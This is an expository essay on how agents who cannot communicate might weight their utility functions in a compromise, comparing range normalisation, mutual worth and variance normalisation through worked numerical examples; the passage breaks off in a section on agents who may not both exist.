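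They could do much better if they had a way to tell themselves apart. In a second version, the trillionaire numbers the players from 1 to 20 and prints each player's number on the back of their letter. Before turning the letter over, the players can all resolve to reply only if their number is between 1 and 5. Five players then reply, and each player's chance of winning rises from 5% to 25%. Any five numbers would work, but 1 to 5 is the obvious choice, so each player can expect the others to think of it. A player who turns out to be number 12 has no reason to break the resolution, because a sixth reply would cancel the prizes. In the cake machine, by contrast, the agent who disliked the flavour could gain by keeping its cake.

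Agents in distant parts of the universe have no numbered list and no shared customs like driving on the left. Oesterheld suspects that most agents who care about distant places have mostly separable values, but thinks they still face coordination problems. If even one agent in the compromise wants something that only needs to happen once, the common sum includes that wish, and everyone has to consider who should fulfil it. They could leave such agents out of the sum, but Oesterheld warns that an agent who excludes others for convenience has reason to expect that agents who reason the same way it does will exclude it in some other way.

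## A beggar and a millionaire: normalising by range and by power

Instead of bargaining over a trade ratio, Alice and Bob could choose the unit of each utility function by a fixed formula. The best-known formula is range normalisation, which gives an agent's worst possible outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. If an agent's utility u can vary from m to M, its normalised utility is

(u − m) / (M − m).

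All the agents then maximise the sum of their normalised utilities, which gives each agent's original utility a weight of 1/(M − m). The original units no longer matter, so we can write a cake lover's utility as 4s + v or as 400s + 100v and get the same result. Oesterheld points out that the formula does not work for utilities without an upper or lower limit.

Alice's utility ranges from 0, if both agents spend everything on Bob, to 15, if they spend everything on her. Bob's ranges from 0 to about 7.63. Normalising by range therefore gives Bob 15/7.63, or about 1.96, times Alice's weight. With these weights, Alice gets 11.14 and Bob gets 3.93, which are both higher than the 10 and 3.16 they would get alone.

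Stuart Armstrong recalls in *Gains from trade* that people at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, once looked for a single way of settling all negotiations. Range normalisation had the most good properties of the weightings they considered, but Armstrong still called it "very silly".

### The case for range normalisation

If two people both prefer A to B, we can't tell whose preference is stronger without knowing how each of them compares A and B with other outcomes. Range normalisation compares a person's preference for A over B with the gap between that person's best and worst outcomes. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, started from the need for such comparisons and derived the rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem on social choice. Karni and Weymark (2024) derived it by adding a condition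 of impartiality to Harsanyi's theorem. Under this condition, society should be indifferent between two gambles if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and nobody else cares.

The drawback is that outcomes nobody would choose can affect the result. Suppose Bob could also do something that left Alice with −15 and helped no one. Her range would double to 30, which would halve her weight and raise the trade ratio to 3.93. Alice would then refuse the deal, since she accepts no ratio above 2.24. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers using the gap between an agent's best policy and a random one instead, but notes that a "random policy" is not well defined. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalising variances.

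Bargaining needs everyone's consent, which social choice usually doesn't require, so Pivato (2007) adapted the rule in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*. His version sets each person's utility to 0 at the status quo and to 1 at the best outcome that person could get without anyone else falling below the status quo. Among the outcomes that leave nobody worse off, the rule picks the one with the highest sum. It coincides with ordinary range normalisation if the status quo is the worst possible outcome for everybody.

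Pivato imagines an arbitrator who has to choose a bargaining rule and whose preferences meet three conditions:

- She prefers one rule to another if it is never worse for anyone and is sometimes better.
- Her preference between two rules stays the same if she mixes each with the same chance of a third rule, even if that chance varies from one bargain to the next.
- She considers all dictatorships equally good, where a dictatorship gives one person the whole gain and leaves everyone else at the status quo.

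An example shows why these conditions lead to a sum. Suppose that rule X gives two people, Kim and Lee, normalised utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, while rule Y gives them 0.6 and 0.8. If the arbitrator tosses a coin between rule X and a dictatorship by Lee, Kim expects 0.4 and Lee expects 0.8. If she instead tosses a coin between rule Y and a lottery that makes Kim dictator with probability 0.2 and Lee with probability 0.8, they again expect 0.4 and 0.8. The arbitrator is indifferent between the dictatorships, so preferring X to Y would mean preferring the first coin toss to the second, even though both give Kim and Lee the same expected utilities. The same reasoning applies to any two rules with equal totals, and a higher total is better by the first condition.

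Pivato proved that an arbitrator who can compare every pair of rules must rank this rule, which economists call relative utilitarianism, at the top. If she cannot compare some pairs, she still never ranks another rule above it. Pivato adapted an argument by Uzi Segal in which each member of society accepts similar conditions. He doubted that real bargainers would accept them, because people tend to think their own dictatorship "not quite as evil" as anyone else's. An agent deciding whether to join a compromise is one of the bargainers, so this result gives it little reason to join.

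### Bargains that nobody can foresee yet

Pivato's other result concerns people who look after their own interests. Someone expects to take part in a long series of bargains, but does not know what they will be about or whom they will involve. Society has to choose one rule for all of them. Pivato assumes that:

- the bargains are independent draws from one probability distribution;
- in each bargain, she is equally likely to have any of the roles, such as landlord or tenant;
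- the rule never leaves anyone below the status quo, and its result does not depend on the units of anyone's utility;
- the amounts at stake are independent of the shape the bargain has after normalisation;
- the average amount at stake is the same in every role.

Under these assumptions, relative utilitarianism gives her the highest expected utility. A rule that ignores units gives her the status quo plus some fraction of the amount at stake. Because the stakes are independent of the shape, her expected gain in a role is the average stake multiplied by the average fraction. The average stake is the same in every role and she is equally likely to be in each one, so she wants the sum of the fractions to be as high as possible.

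Suppose a bargain could give the two sides the fractions (1, 0), (0.9, 0.5) or (0, 1), or any mixture of these. Relative utilitarianism picks (0.9, 0.5), which gives an average of 0.7 to someone equally likely to be on either side. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give each side about 0.64.

Pivato calls the last two assumptions fairly restrictive. Without them, a similar theorem holds, but the best rule may weight the roles differently in bargains of different shapes. He also warns that once people know which bargain they are in, they can probably find a rule that suits them better, so they would have to bind themselves in advance and face serious consequences for breaking their commitments.

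Even under these assumptions, the rule is best only among rules that ignore units. Pivato shows that the plain sum is better if the units are comparable and each role is equally likely, whatever the distribution of bargains. With the cake machine, for example, Pivato's rule gives double weight for each flavour to the agent who likes it less, so each agent sends its cake to the other and expects 1.8 on day one, compared with 2.2 under one pair of weights for both flavours.

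### The beggar and the millionaire

Oesterheld objects to ordinary range normalisation because it would leave some agents worse off than no compromise. In his example, a beggar and a millionaire want different things. If the compromise gives their preferences equal weight, the millionaire spends half her money on the beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

Oesterheld gives no figures, so suppose the millionaire has $1,000,000 and the beggar has $100. When either of them spends y dollars on someone's goals, that person gets a utility of √y, and returns diminish separately for each spender, as they did for Bob. If each spends only on their own goals, the millionaire has a utility of 1,000 and the beggar has 10. If both spent everything on one person, that person would have 1,010. Both utilities therefore range from 0 to 1,010, so range normalisation gives them equal weights, and each person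 splits their own money evenly between the two sets of goals. Both then have a utility of about 714, which is a gain of 704 for the beggar and a loss of 286 for the millionaire.

Some deals would help both the beggar and the millionaire. If the millionaire spent $100 on the beggar, she would lose 0.05 units of utility and he would gain 10. If the beggar spent $19 on her, he would lose 1 and she would gain about 4.4. Range normalisation misses such deals because it ignores what each has to begin with.

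The problem remains even when agents have equal resources. Oesterheld describes an agent whose strongest preference, by far, is to bring about a state that is only rarely attainable. A second, equally powerful agent cares only about whether the world is in a good state or a bad one, and most of the decisions the two face affect the chance of a good state.

Suppose the rare state, which has a utility of 1 for the first agent, is attainable 1% of the time, and he can then bring it about without help. The rest of the time, he can get at most 0.01. On his own he expects 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. In the other 99% of cases, either agent could raise the chance of achieving the second agent's goal by, say, 30 percentage points. That adds 0.3 to the normalised sum, far more than the 0.01 the first agent could get, so both agents work for the second agent's goal. The first agent then gets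 utility only in the 1% of cases when the rare state is attainable, and his expected utility falls to 0.01.

### Why a foreseen loser would refuse

Agents who cannot communicate have reason to cooperate only if each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Suppose the beggar accepts range normalisation because he gains from it. The millionaire, following the same reasoning, refuses because she does not gain. His acceptance is therefore little evidence that she will accept, so Oesterheld concludes that range normalisation may not be so neutral after all.

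Being updateless would not change her mind. As Treutlein argues, even an updateless agent will not join a compromise that is a bad deal by its prior. The same is true of agents who know very little about their potential partners.

The millionaire would have a reason to accept range normalisation if she did not know which of the two she was. Someone with an even chance of being either would expect a utility of 505 with no deal and 714 under range normalisation. Oesterheld grants that equal weights seem reasonable from such an original position, and that updatelessness adds to their appeal. But the millionaire has no such reason if her prior already includes her wealth.

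### A slug and a galaxy

Armstrong made the same complaint about power in *Gains from trade*. In his example, a New Republic that rules a galaxy meets a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If they normalise their utilities without regard to power, a sizeable part of the galaxy's output will go to the slug. Armstrong adds that it makes no sense to give the slug's preferences the same weight as the Republic's, because the Republic's combine those of countless individuals.

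His alternative, the "mutual worth" rule, is based on what the agents offer each other. When two agents agree to maximise a common sum, each gives the other's utility function some influence over its own decisions. Armstrong therefore sets each agent's utility to 0 at the default, which is what it gets without a deal, and to 1 at what it would get if it fully controlled both agents' decisions. The agents then maximise the sum of these normalised utilities.

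*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes both rules as measuring utility by the most an agent would pay to switch from one outcome to another. With range normalisation, the agent pays to have the best possible decisions instead of the worst, while under mutual worth it pays for control of the other agent.

Full control of the slug would get the Republic one more leaf, while full control of the Republic would get the slug a galaxy's worth of leaves. The rule counts each of these gains as 1, so it multiplies the Republic's utility by an enormous number and divides the slug's by an enormous number. The Republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum.

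The beggar and the millionaire show the same effect with numbers. The beggar could add 10 to the millionaire's utility at most, and she could add 1,000 to his, so her weight is 100 times his:

| Rule | Millionaire spends on beggar | Millionaire's utility | Beggar's utility | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | $0 | 1,000 | 10 | 505 |
| Range normalisation | $500,000 | 714 | 714 | 714 |
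| Nash solution | about $7,100 | 1,006 | 85 | 546 |
| Pivato's version | about $5,700 | 1,007 | 76 | 542 |
| Mutual worth | about $100 | 1,010 | 10.1 | 510 |

Under mutual worth, the beggar spends all but a cent of his money on the millionaire, and she spends about $100 on him. She gains almost everything she could have by controlling him, and his utility rises by 0.1. Both have reason to accept, though the beggar's is slight. The Nash solution and Pivato's version also keep the millionaire above her default, but leave the beggar with seven or eight times as much as he had alone.

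### The argument from ignorance

The mutual worth rule doesn't guarantee that both sides gain. Suppose the best available outcome gives one agent ½ and the other −¼ on Armstrong's scale. The total is ¼, which is more than the default total of 0, so the rule picks this outcome even though one agent loses.

Armstrong argues that agents should accept this risk if they do not know whom they will deal with. As a first approximation, an agent may assume that it is as likely to face a given situation as its mirror image. It then has an even chance of gaining ½ or losing ¼, so its expected gain is ⅛. A rule that forbade all losses would prevent both outcomes, and its expected gain would be zero.

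A similar comparison applies to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If that solution gives each agent a normalised utility of h, the total is 2h. Mutual worth picks the highest total available, x + y, so an agent equally likely to be on either side expects (x + y)/2, which is at least h.

Armstrong also expects losses to be rare and limited. No agent can get more than 1, and the total is never below 0, so no agent can lose more than 1, which is also the most it could have gained. The New Republic can therefore lose no more than the value it places on a leaf, while a weak agent risks more but could also gain more.

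The cake machine also illustrates how forbidding losses can lower what both agents expect to get. If neither agent could do worse than alone, whichever flavour came up, each could expect at most about 1.87 on day one. By accepting that one of them would get nothing, they raised this to 2.2.

But the gain comes from agreeing early and does not depend on the mutual worth formula. Treutlein points out that agents can also apply the Nash solution to their expected utilities. Doing so on day one gives each cake agent 2.2, while the mutual worth rule gives only 1.8 if the agents wait and apply it separately to each flavour. Treutlein adds that the Nash solution also maximises a weighted sum.

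### When a slightly richer agent takes everything

In the comments on *Gains from trade*, Wei Dai described what happens if utilities are linear. Suppose Erin has 11 units of a resource, Carol has 10, and each values every unit equally. Erin could gain at most Carol's 10 units, so each unit adds 1/10 to her normalised utility. Carol could gain at most 11, so each unit adds 1/11 to hers. Every unit adds more to the sum if Erin has it, so she gets all 21.

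Another commenter showed that this could make Erin refuse a gift. If somebody offered her 5 more units on condition that Carol got 7, Erin would have 16 and Carol 17. Both would be richer before the trade, but the rule would then award everything to Carol. The commenter suggested that the agents could avoid this by fixing the default before the offer arrives.

Armstrong accepted Wei Dai's example but replied that any rule that maximises a sum has this feature. If the possible outcomes lie along a straight line, the highest sum is almost always at one end. He saw no reason to prefer the middle, since utilities already reflect an agent's attitude to risk. He thought that in practice returns usually diminish and the straight stretches would be short.

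The reply does not help Carol, who had 10 units before the trade and none afterwards. A commenter answered that ensuring nobody loses generally means choosing the outcome first and then the weights, as Treutlein later recommended.

### Agents who are easily satisfied

In Wei Dai's other example, two agents each have one unit of a resource. One has linear utility. The other has linear utility up to one unit, but each further unit adds only a ninth as much, and beyond 1.9 units it wants nothing more. Its utility can therefore rise only from 1 to 1.1. Mutual worth scales this gain of 0.1 to 1 by multiplying the agent's utility by ten. Each unit between 1 and 1.9 now adds 10/9 to the sum, compared with 1 if the linear agent keeps it, so the easily satisfied agent gets 1.9 units and the linear agent gets 0.1.

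Armstrong agreed, and attributed the problem more to the low ceiling on what the agent could gain than to diminishing returns themselves. He also gave a contrary case, in which the linear agent's utility jumps to 2 when it has 1.05 units. That agent would then get exactly 1.05 units and the other would get 0.95.

Someone else applied the point to the slug, which would gain little utility from full control of the galaxy if it cared almost exclusively about its own leaf. Its utility function could then get the larger multiplier. If everyone bargained this way, agents would benefit from changing their own preferences to care less about things beyond their control. Another commenter expected a dystopia in which people would do this, or seek out partners whom the rule would force to hand over their resources. Armstrong answered that an agent with little to gain also has little to lose. This limits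 the loss in utility but not in resources. The linear agent in Wei Dai's example loses 90% of what it owned.

Mutual worth does not always favour the richer side. Armstrong described a poorer agent with $1,000 and a richer one with $1,100. For the poorer agent, losing everything would be as bad as winning all $2,100 would be good. For the richer agent, losing everything would be only half as bad as winning would be good. The sum is 1 − ½ = ½ if the poorer agent takes the money and 1 − 1 = 0 if the richer one does, so the poorer agent gets all the money.

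### Agents who know where they stand

Several commenters doubted that agents would be as ignorant as Armstrong's argument requires. Most agents have at least a rough idea of how they compare with likely partners. Suppose Carol, who has 10 units, has an even chance of meeting Erin, who has 11, or Dave, who has 1. If utilities are linear, she either loses everything to Erin or takes Dave's unit. On average she ends up with 5.5 units, compared with 10 if she makes no deal.

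Armstrong conceded that Carol should choose a different rule. She would do best with the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, and would also prefer a restricted version of mutual worth that allows only improvements for both sides. He had been assuming maximum ignorance about the other agents' abilities and values. He said the conclusion would change if Dave were only slightly poorer than Carol. With linear utilities, though, it barely changes, since if Dave had 9 units, Carol would expect 9.5, still a little less than she has.

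Adding x and y is also a problem when an agent's scale differs between situations. Full control of the other's decisions is worth 10 to the millionaire and 1,000 to the beggar, but normalising counts both gains as 1. Suppose you are equally likely to be in either position, and that on the normalised scale you gain ½ when rich and lose ¼ when poor. Your expected gain on that scale is ⅛, but in the original units you have an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 250.

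Armstrong replied that an agent could face both a situation and its mirror image at either scale. He pictured someone who can make ten million different goods and meets a partner who wants only one of them and offers only one other. Even if the first agent is far more powerful overall, this trade could take any form. His critic thought the two scales would almost certainly not balance in this way. Armstrong admitted that a rigorous answer would need a proper prior over unknown partners, and that specific counterexamples were easy to find.

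For his own rule, Pivato assumes that the amounts at stake are independent of the shape of the bargain and equal on average in every role, which makes it legitimate to add normalised gains across roles. Weak and strong agents who can guess their usual role have no reason to make those assumptions.

### Lying about preferences

All of this assumes that the utility functions are known. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under mutual worth, a liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any definite outcome with a higher normalised sum than the default. The liar understates how much they value every other such outcome until none of them beats the default, so the rule chooses the one the liar wants.

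The liar also has to keep the same scale, since understating its best outcome would change what a utility of 1 stands for. It can do this by pretending to love an option that the other agent hates. The rule will never pick that option, but including it fixes the top of the liar's scale.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would protect honest agents no better, because a liar can force any definite outcome that is better for both agents than the default. If both agents lie this way, they usually end up with no deal. Armstrong left open how much damage small lies would do, and whether lying would still benefit an agent who did not know the other's preferences.

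### Alice and Bob under mutual worth

Control of Bob's 5 units would raise Alice's utility from 10 to 15. Control of Alice's 10 units would raise Bob's from 3.16 to 7.63. The ratio of these gains, 5 to 4.47, gives a trade ratio of about 1.12, which is below the 1.58 that Bob needs:

| Rule | Alice's 0 and 1 | Bob's 0 and 1 | Trade ratio | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | – | – | 10 | 3.16 |
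| Range normalisation | 0 and 15 | 0 and 7.63 | 1.96 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Pivato's version | 10 and 12.5 | 3.16 and 4.47 | 1.91 | 11.36 | 3.82 |
| Mutual worth | 10 and 15 | 3.16 and 7.63 | 1.12 | 13.75 | 2.24 |

Unlike range normalisation, mutual worth leaves out what each agent already has. Switching to it shrinks Alice's scale from 15 to 5, which triples her weight. Bob's scale shrinks only from 7.63 to 4.47, so his weight rises by about 70%.

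Armstrong's argument from ignorance holds here for an agent with an even chance of being Alice or Bob. Alice gains 0.75 on her normalised scale and Bob loses 0.21, so the agent expects to gain 0.27. Under the version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution that also counts outcomes one agent would refuse, it would expect to gain only 0.19. But Bob knows which agent he is, and he would rather keep his 5 units. If the two allowed only improvements for both, as Armstrong suggested they could, the ratio would rise to 1.58. Alice would then get 12.5, and Bob would get what he had alone.

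## Two players with gifts of unequal value: normalising by variance

Range normalisation sets the unit of an agent's utility from its best and worst outcomes and ignores everything in between. Variance normalisation uses all the outcomes. An agent's variance is the average squared distance between its utilities and their mean μ, and the standard deviation σ is the square root of the variance. The rule replaces each agent's utility u with

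(u − μ) / σ.

Every agent's normalised utility then has a variance of 1. Subtracting the mean does not affect the choice, so the rule in effect weights each agent's utility by 1/σ. As with range normalisation, the original units make no difference.

### Which options to average over

To calculate an average, we need to know how likely each option is. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord discuss how to choose these probabilities in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and has to combine theories that measure value in different units. The mathematics is the same if we replace the theories with agents.

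MacAskill and colleagues calculate variance using a prior over all the options that the decision-maker might ever face. If they used current beliefs instead, the weights would change whenever the decision-maker learned something. Agents with different priors would calculate different variances, but they reply that any method of combining preferences has problems when people disagree about probabilities.

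Normalising within each decision separately would be easier, but it would treat every decision as equally important to everyone and can lead to circular choices. In a simplified version of an example from MacAskill and colleagues, three agents have equal weights. Two prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. When there are only two options, normalising makes everyone's preference the same size, so the majority wins. The group then chooses B over A, C over B and A over C. Normalising across all decisions avoids this, although agents will rarely know how one option compares with every other they might have faced. MacAskill and colleagues accept this limitation because they want a standard for the right choice rather than a practical procedure.

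Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can still recommend a series of choices that is worse in expectation than the opposite choices according to every theory involved. The cake agents lost out in this way when they rescaled for each flavour.

### The argument from equal say

MacAskill and colleagues judge a rule by whether it gives equally probable theories an equal say. Their example against range normalisation is Sophie, who could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so under this rule Sophie should tell the truth.

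The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at the top or the bottom of its scale, which gives it a high variance for its range. Most options are near the middle of the utilitarian scale, so utilitarianism has a low variance for its range. Variance normalisation therefore gives the absolutist theory much less weight than range normalisation does.

A geometric argument also supports the rule. With n options, an agent's utilities are the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space. An agent that is indifferent between all the options has equal coordinates and does not affect which option has the highest sum. MacAskill and colleagues measure an agent's influence by its distance from the nearest such point. Straight-line distance depends only on the standard deviation of the agent's utilities, so agents with equal variances have equal influence. Other measures of distance lead to other rules.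 For example, if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

### Equal influence on a shared decision

MacAskill and colleagues' other argument is based on voting power, a voter's chance of deciding an election when nobody knows how the others will vote. Oesterheld credits Cotton-Barratt with a 2013 proof that, under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation gives every player equal voting power.

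Suppose a group ranks its options by a sum of utilities, and we add one more agent's utility with a tiny weight. This can reverse the ranking of two options only if the group was almost indifferent between them. If the new agent's utilities for the two options are twice as far apart, a reversal is twice as likely, and the agent also gains twice as much from a reversal. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so agents with equal variances expect the same benefit from a little extra weight.

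The proof assumes strong ignorance about the decisions to come and about what the rest of the group wants:

- The options in a decision are interchangeable, so relabelling them would not change the probability of any pattern of group scores.
- The probability density of the group's scores is above zero almost everywhere.
- The chance that one option is available does not depend on which others are.

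It also needs two technical conditions, which make the probabilities vary smoothly and keep the averages finite.

Variance normalisation equalises, across players, the chance of changing the chosen option multiplied by the benefit of changing it, measured in the units the rule sets. Treutlein describes the result as making all players equally likely to change the chosen option, but a different rule does that, by equalising the average gap between options instead of the average squared gap.

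Even with this correction, the theorem compares having slightly more influence over a shared decision with having slightly less. It does not include the disagreement point, which a trader needs to decide whether to share the decision at all.

This gap matters less for moral theories, which have no resources to take elsewhere, as beggars and millionaires do. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) applied the Nash bargaining solution to moral theories and found it unclear what the disagreement point should be. It could be each theory's worst available result, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide everything, or the result of doing nothing. They tentatively concluded that at least one version of the weighted sum was better than bargaining.

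### Values that are hard to benefit

Lukas Gloor gives another reason for the rule in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which discusses cooperation between agents in distant parts of the universe. Some values are hard to benefit, so there is usually little at stake for them and their variance is low. Variance normalisation compensates by giving them more weight, which makes it especially important to take a rare chance to benefit them a great deal.

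We can test this on Oesterheld's agent who most wants a state that is rarely attainable. In the numerical version, this agent could get a utility of 1 in 1% of decisions and at most 0.01 in the rest, while the second agent had 0.3 at stake in those other decisions. Suppose each agent is equally likely to get what is at stake or not. The first agent's variance, averaged over all decisions, is then about 0.0025 and the second's is about 0.022, so the first agent's weight is about three times the second's.

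If reaching the rare state required a certain loss of 1 to the second agent, the compromise would now favour the first agent, whereas range normalisation would leave a tie. In the other 99% of decisions, however, the first agent's 0.01 counts as about 0.03 against the second agent's 0.3. Both agents still work for the second agent's goal, and the first agent still expects 0.01, about half of what he would get alone. The extra weight protects his rare opportunities, which he already had without a deal.

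### A player who could never gain

Treutlein argues against variance normalisation with an example in which player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to give player 2 three. Player 2 can either do nothing or take an action that costs player 1 three units and player 2 one. The possible payoffs are:

| | Player 2 does nothing | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does nothing | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) |
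| Player 1 gives | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, both players have a variance of 2.5 and therefore equal weights. The sum is highest at (−1, 3), where player 1 has lost 1 compared with the default of (0, 0).

But player 1 gets at most 0 in all four outcomes, so it cannot gain from any deal. Treutlein assumes that every player can gain from some deal, which is false in this example. Player 1 would have reason to refuse any compromise that required it to give a gift, whatever rule produced that compromise.

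The result also depends on player 2's harmful option, which nobody would want to use. Without it, the standard deviations would be 0.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, and player 1 would have three times player 2's weight. The gift would then leave the sum unchanged. With the harmful option, player 1's utilities are more spread out, so player 1 has less weight and has to give.

### A repaired example

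A small change makes gains possible for both players while leaving the problem in place. Player 1's gift still costs 1 and gives player 2 three. Player 2 now also has a gift, which costs 1 and gives player 1 half a unit. If the four outcomes are equally likely, player 1's mean utility is −0.25 and its variance is 0.3125. Player 2's mean is 1 and its variance is 2.5, which is eight times as high. Player 1's weight is therefore √8, or about 2.83, times player 2's:

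| Who gives | Player 1 (u₁) | Player 2 (u₂) | 2.83u₁ + u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 | −1 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Only player 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.41 |
| Both | −0.5 | 2 | 0.59 |

The rule makes both players give, which leaves player 1 with −0.5. This time, a better deal exists. If player 2 always gives and player 1 gives with probability 0.4, player 1 expects 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.1 and player 2 expects 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2.

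The result does not depend on all four outcomes being equally likely. As long as the two gifts are independent and neither is certain or impossible, player 1's weight is between two and three times player 2's. Both gifts raise the sum at any ratio in that range.

The example also shows that an agent can influence a compromise and still lose from it. If the players maximised player 2's utility alone, only player 1 would give, and it would get −1. Counting player 1's utility as well raises this to −0.5, but player 1 would do better still by keeping its gift and making no deal.

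### Alice and Bob under variance normalisation

Suppose every way of dividing each agent's resources is equally likely. Alice's utility then has a variance of about 10.42, and Bob's about 1.67. The first is 6.25 times the second, so the trade ratio is √6.25 = 2.5. Each agent spends 3.125 units on Bob, which gives him a utility of 5 and leaves Alice with 8.75. Alice would have 10 without a deal, so she refuses.

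This result depends on the distribution. If we treat all the levels of utility that each agent can give Bob as equally likely, rather than all amounts of spending on him, the trade ratio falls to about 2.11. Alice then gets 10.56 and Bob gets 4.22, and both accept. Each distribution is a natural way to express ignorance about what the agents will do, but Alice's consent depends on which one they use.

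Variance normalisation is less sensitive than range normalisation to unlikely extremes. When Bob could also do something that left Alice with −15, range normalisation doubled the trade ratio to 3.93. Suppose this option leaves Bob with 0 and has a probability of one in a thousand, while all divisions of resources are otherwise equally likely. Under variance normalisation, the ratio rises only from 2.5 to 2.54.

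However, variance normalisation does no better than range normalisation for the beggar and the millionaire. If all divisions of their money are equally likely, their utilities have equal variances, so they again get equal weights and the millionaire loses 286.

### Requiring equal gains

Under Oesterheld's other criterion, the weights should give every agent the same expected gain over the disagreement point, which makes the compromise equally attractive to all. In a Center on Long-Term Risk post, Gloor at one point treats variance normalisation and equal gains as the same rule, but they differ in the gift example, where variance weights give one player a gain and the other a loss.

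Oesterheld calls the criterion underspecified, partly because a gain has to be measured against a baseline. The obvious baseline is what an agent would get if nobody compromised. Another is what the agent should expect if it refuses to compromise, given what its refusal implies about similar agents. A third is what it would get if the others compromised without it and left its utility out of the sum.

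The choice of baseline matters for agents with common values. Suppose an agent knows that another agent with the same utility function has already joined the compromise. Compared with a world where nobody compromises, it may gain a great deal. But compared with staying out, it may gain little or nothing by joining, because the others will promote its goal anyway.

Oesterheld suggests making gains proportional to the resources each set of values brings to the compromise. One possible guide is the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member contributes to a group. It is the amount a member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join.

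Taking the players' resources into account can change the result greatly. If the two had to gain equally, the millionaire would spend about $385 on the beggar, and each would gain about 9.8. If their gains had to be proportional to their money, the millionaire's gain would be 10,000 times the beggar's. She can gain at most 10, so the beggar would gain at most about 0.001.

Even without this adjustment, saying that two gains are equal requires comparing one agent's units with another's, which was the original problem. Oesterheld points out that a mistake does less harm here, since it changes how the agents share the gains but still leaves everyone with one. In the more detailed recipe in Gloor's post, variance only supplies the units for measuring gains, and a bargaining solution adjusts the weights until the gains are roughly equal. For Alice and Bob, with variance calculated from equally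 likely divisions of resources, the results are:

| Rule | Trade ratio | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | 10 | 3.16 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.5 | 8.75 | 5 |
| Equal gains in the original units | 2.03 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Equal gains in variance units | 1.88 | 11.48 | 3.75 |

Changing the units in which we compare gains gives Alice about 0.6 more utility and Bob 0.3 less, but both still do better than they would alone.

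### When no weights give everyone a gain

Sometimes the agents can find a deal with equal gains but no weights that reliably lead to it. Oesterheld's example is the three cake players, who know exactly what everyone owns. They could raise their utilities from 3, 3 and 1 to 5, 4 and 2 by giving player 1 one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 the other strawberry cake, and player 3 the other two vanilla cakes. But almost any choice of weights leaves at least one player with no cake.

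In Oesterheld's units, the best deal with equal gains gives each player about 1.57 more than it had. Player 1 gets about 2.29 vanilla cakes, player 2 gets about 1.14 strawberry cakes, and player 3 gets the rest. This deal maximises a weighted sum only if the weights are in the ratio 2:1:4. With those weights, players 1 and 3 tie for vanilla and players 2 and 3 tie for strawberry. The weighted sum is 24, the same as if player 3 got all six cakes, so the weights again do not determine the division.

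The two players with gifts have the same problem. If player 1's weight is less than twice player 2's, only player 1 gives. If it is between two and three times player 2's, both give, and if it is more than three times, only player 2 gives. One player loses in each case. At exactly three times, player 1's gift does not affect the sum, so the players still need to choose the probability that player 1 gives. Both gain only if this probability is between 1/3 and 1/2.

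Oesterheld suspects that suitable weights exist if everyone's expected gains change continuously as the weights change. The example of Alice and Bob meets this condition, because their spending changes gradually with the trade ratio. In the cake-cutting and gift examples, however, a tiny change in the weights can redirect a whole cake or cancel a gift.

Uncertainty about future decisions can smooth out these jumps. Suppose the two players expect many opportunities to give, and each gift still lowers the giver's utility by 1. Player 1's gifts provide a benefit between 0 and 6, and player 2's provide a benefit between 0 and 1, with all values in each range equally likely. The average benefits are still 3 and 0.5. As player 1's weight rises, player 1 gradually gives less often and player 2 gives more often. When player 1's weight is about 4.8 times player 2's, each player expects to gain about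 0.28 per round. If giving and not giving were equally likely, variance normalisation, with the variance averaged over decisions as MacAskill and colleagues propose, would set player 1's weight at only about 3.1 times player 2's. Player 1 would then expect to lose about 0.03 per round, even though other weights would benefit both players.

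## Agents who may not both exist: whether to honour a deal made from the prior

Unlike the two players with gifts, agents who can never make contact may not know whether they have a partner. Each has to decide how much to give up for a partner that may not exist, and the answer can change once the agent takes its own existence into account.

Armstrong's model of this problem has several separate rooms. The agent in room i exists with probability qᵢ and wants to maximise a utility function uᵢ. It can act only in its own room, but what it does there can raise other agents' utilities while lowering its own. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the others want. Armstrong leaves out the case of infinitely many rooms. He also sets aside the choice of units, and counts a deal as fair if each side gains the same amount on its own scale.

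### The double decrease

Suppose there are two rooms, and each agent can give up x²/2 of its own utility to raise the other's by x. As when Alice helped Bob, an agent that has already given x loses about x for each further unit it gives. If both agents certainly exist, each should give 1, because beyond that the giver would lose more than the other gained. Each then loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

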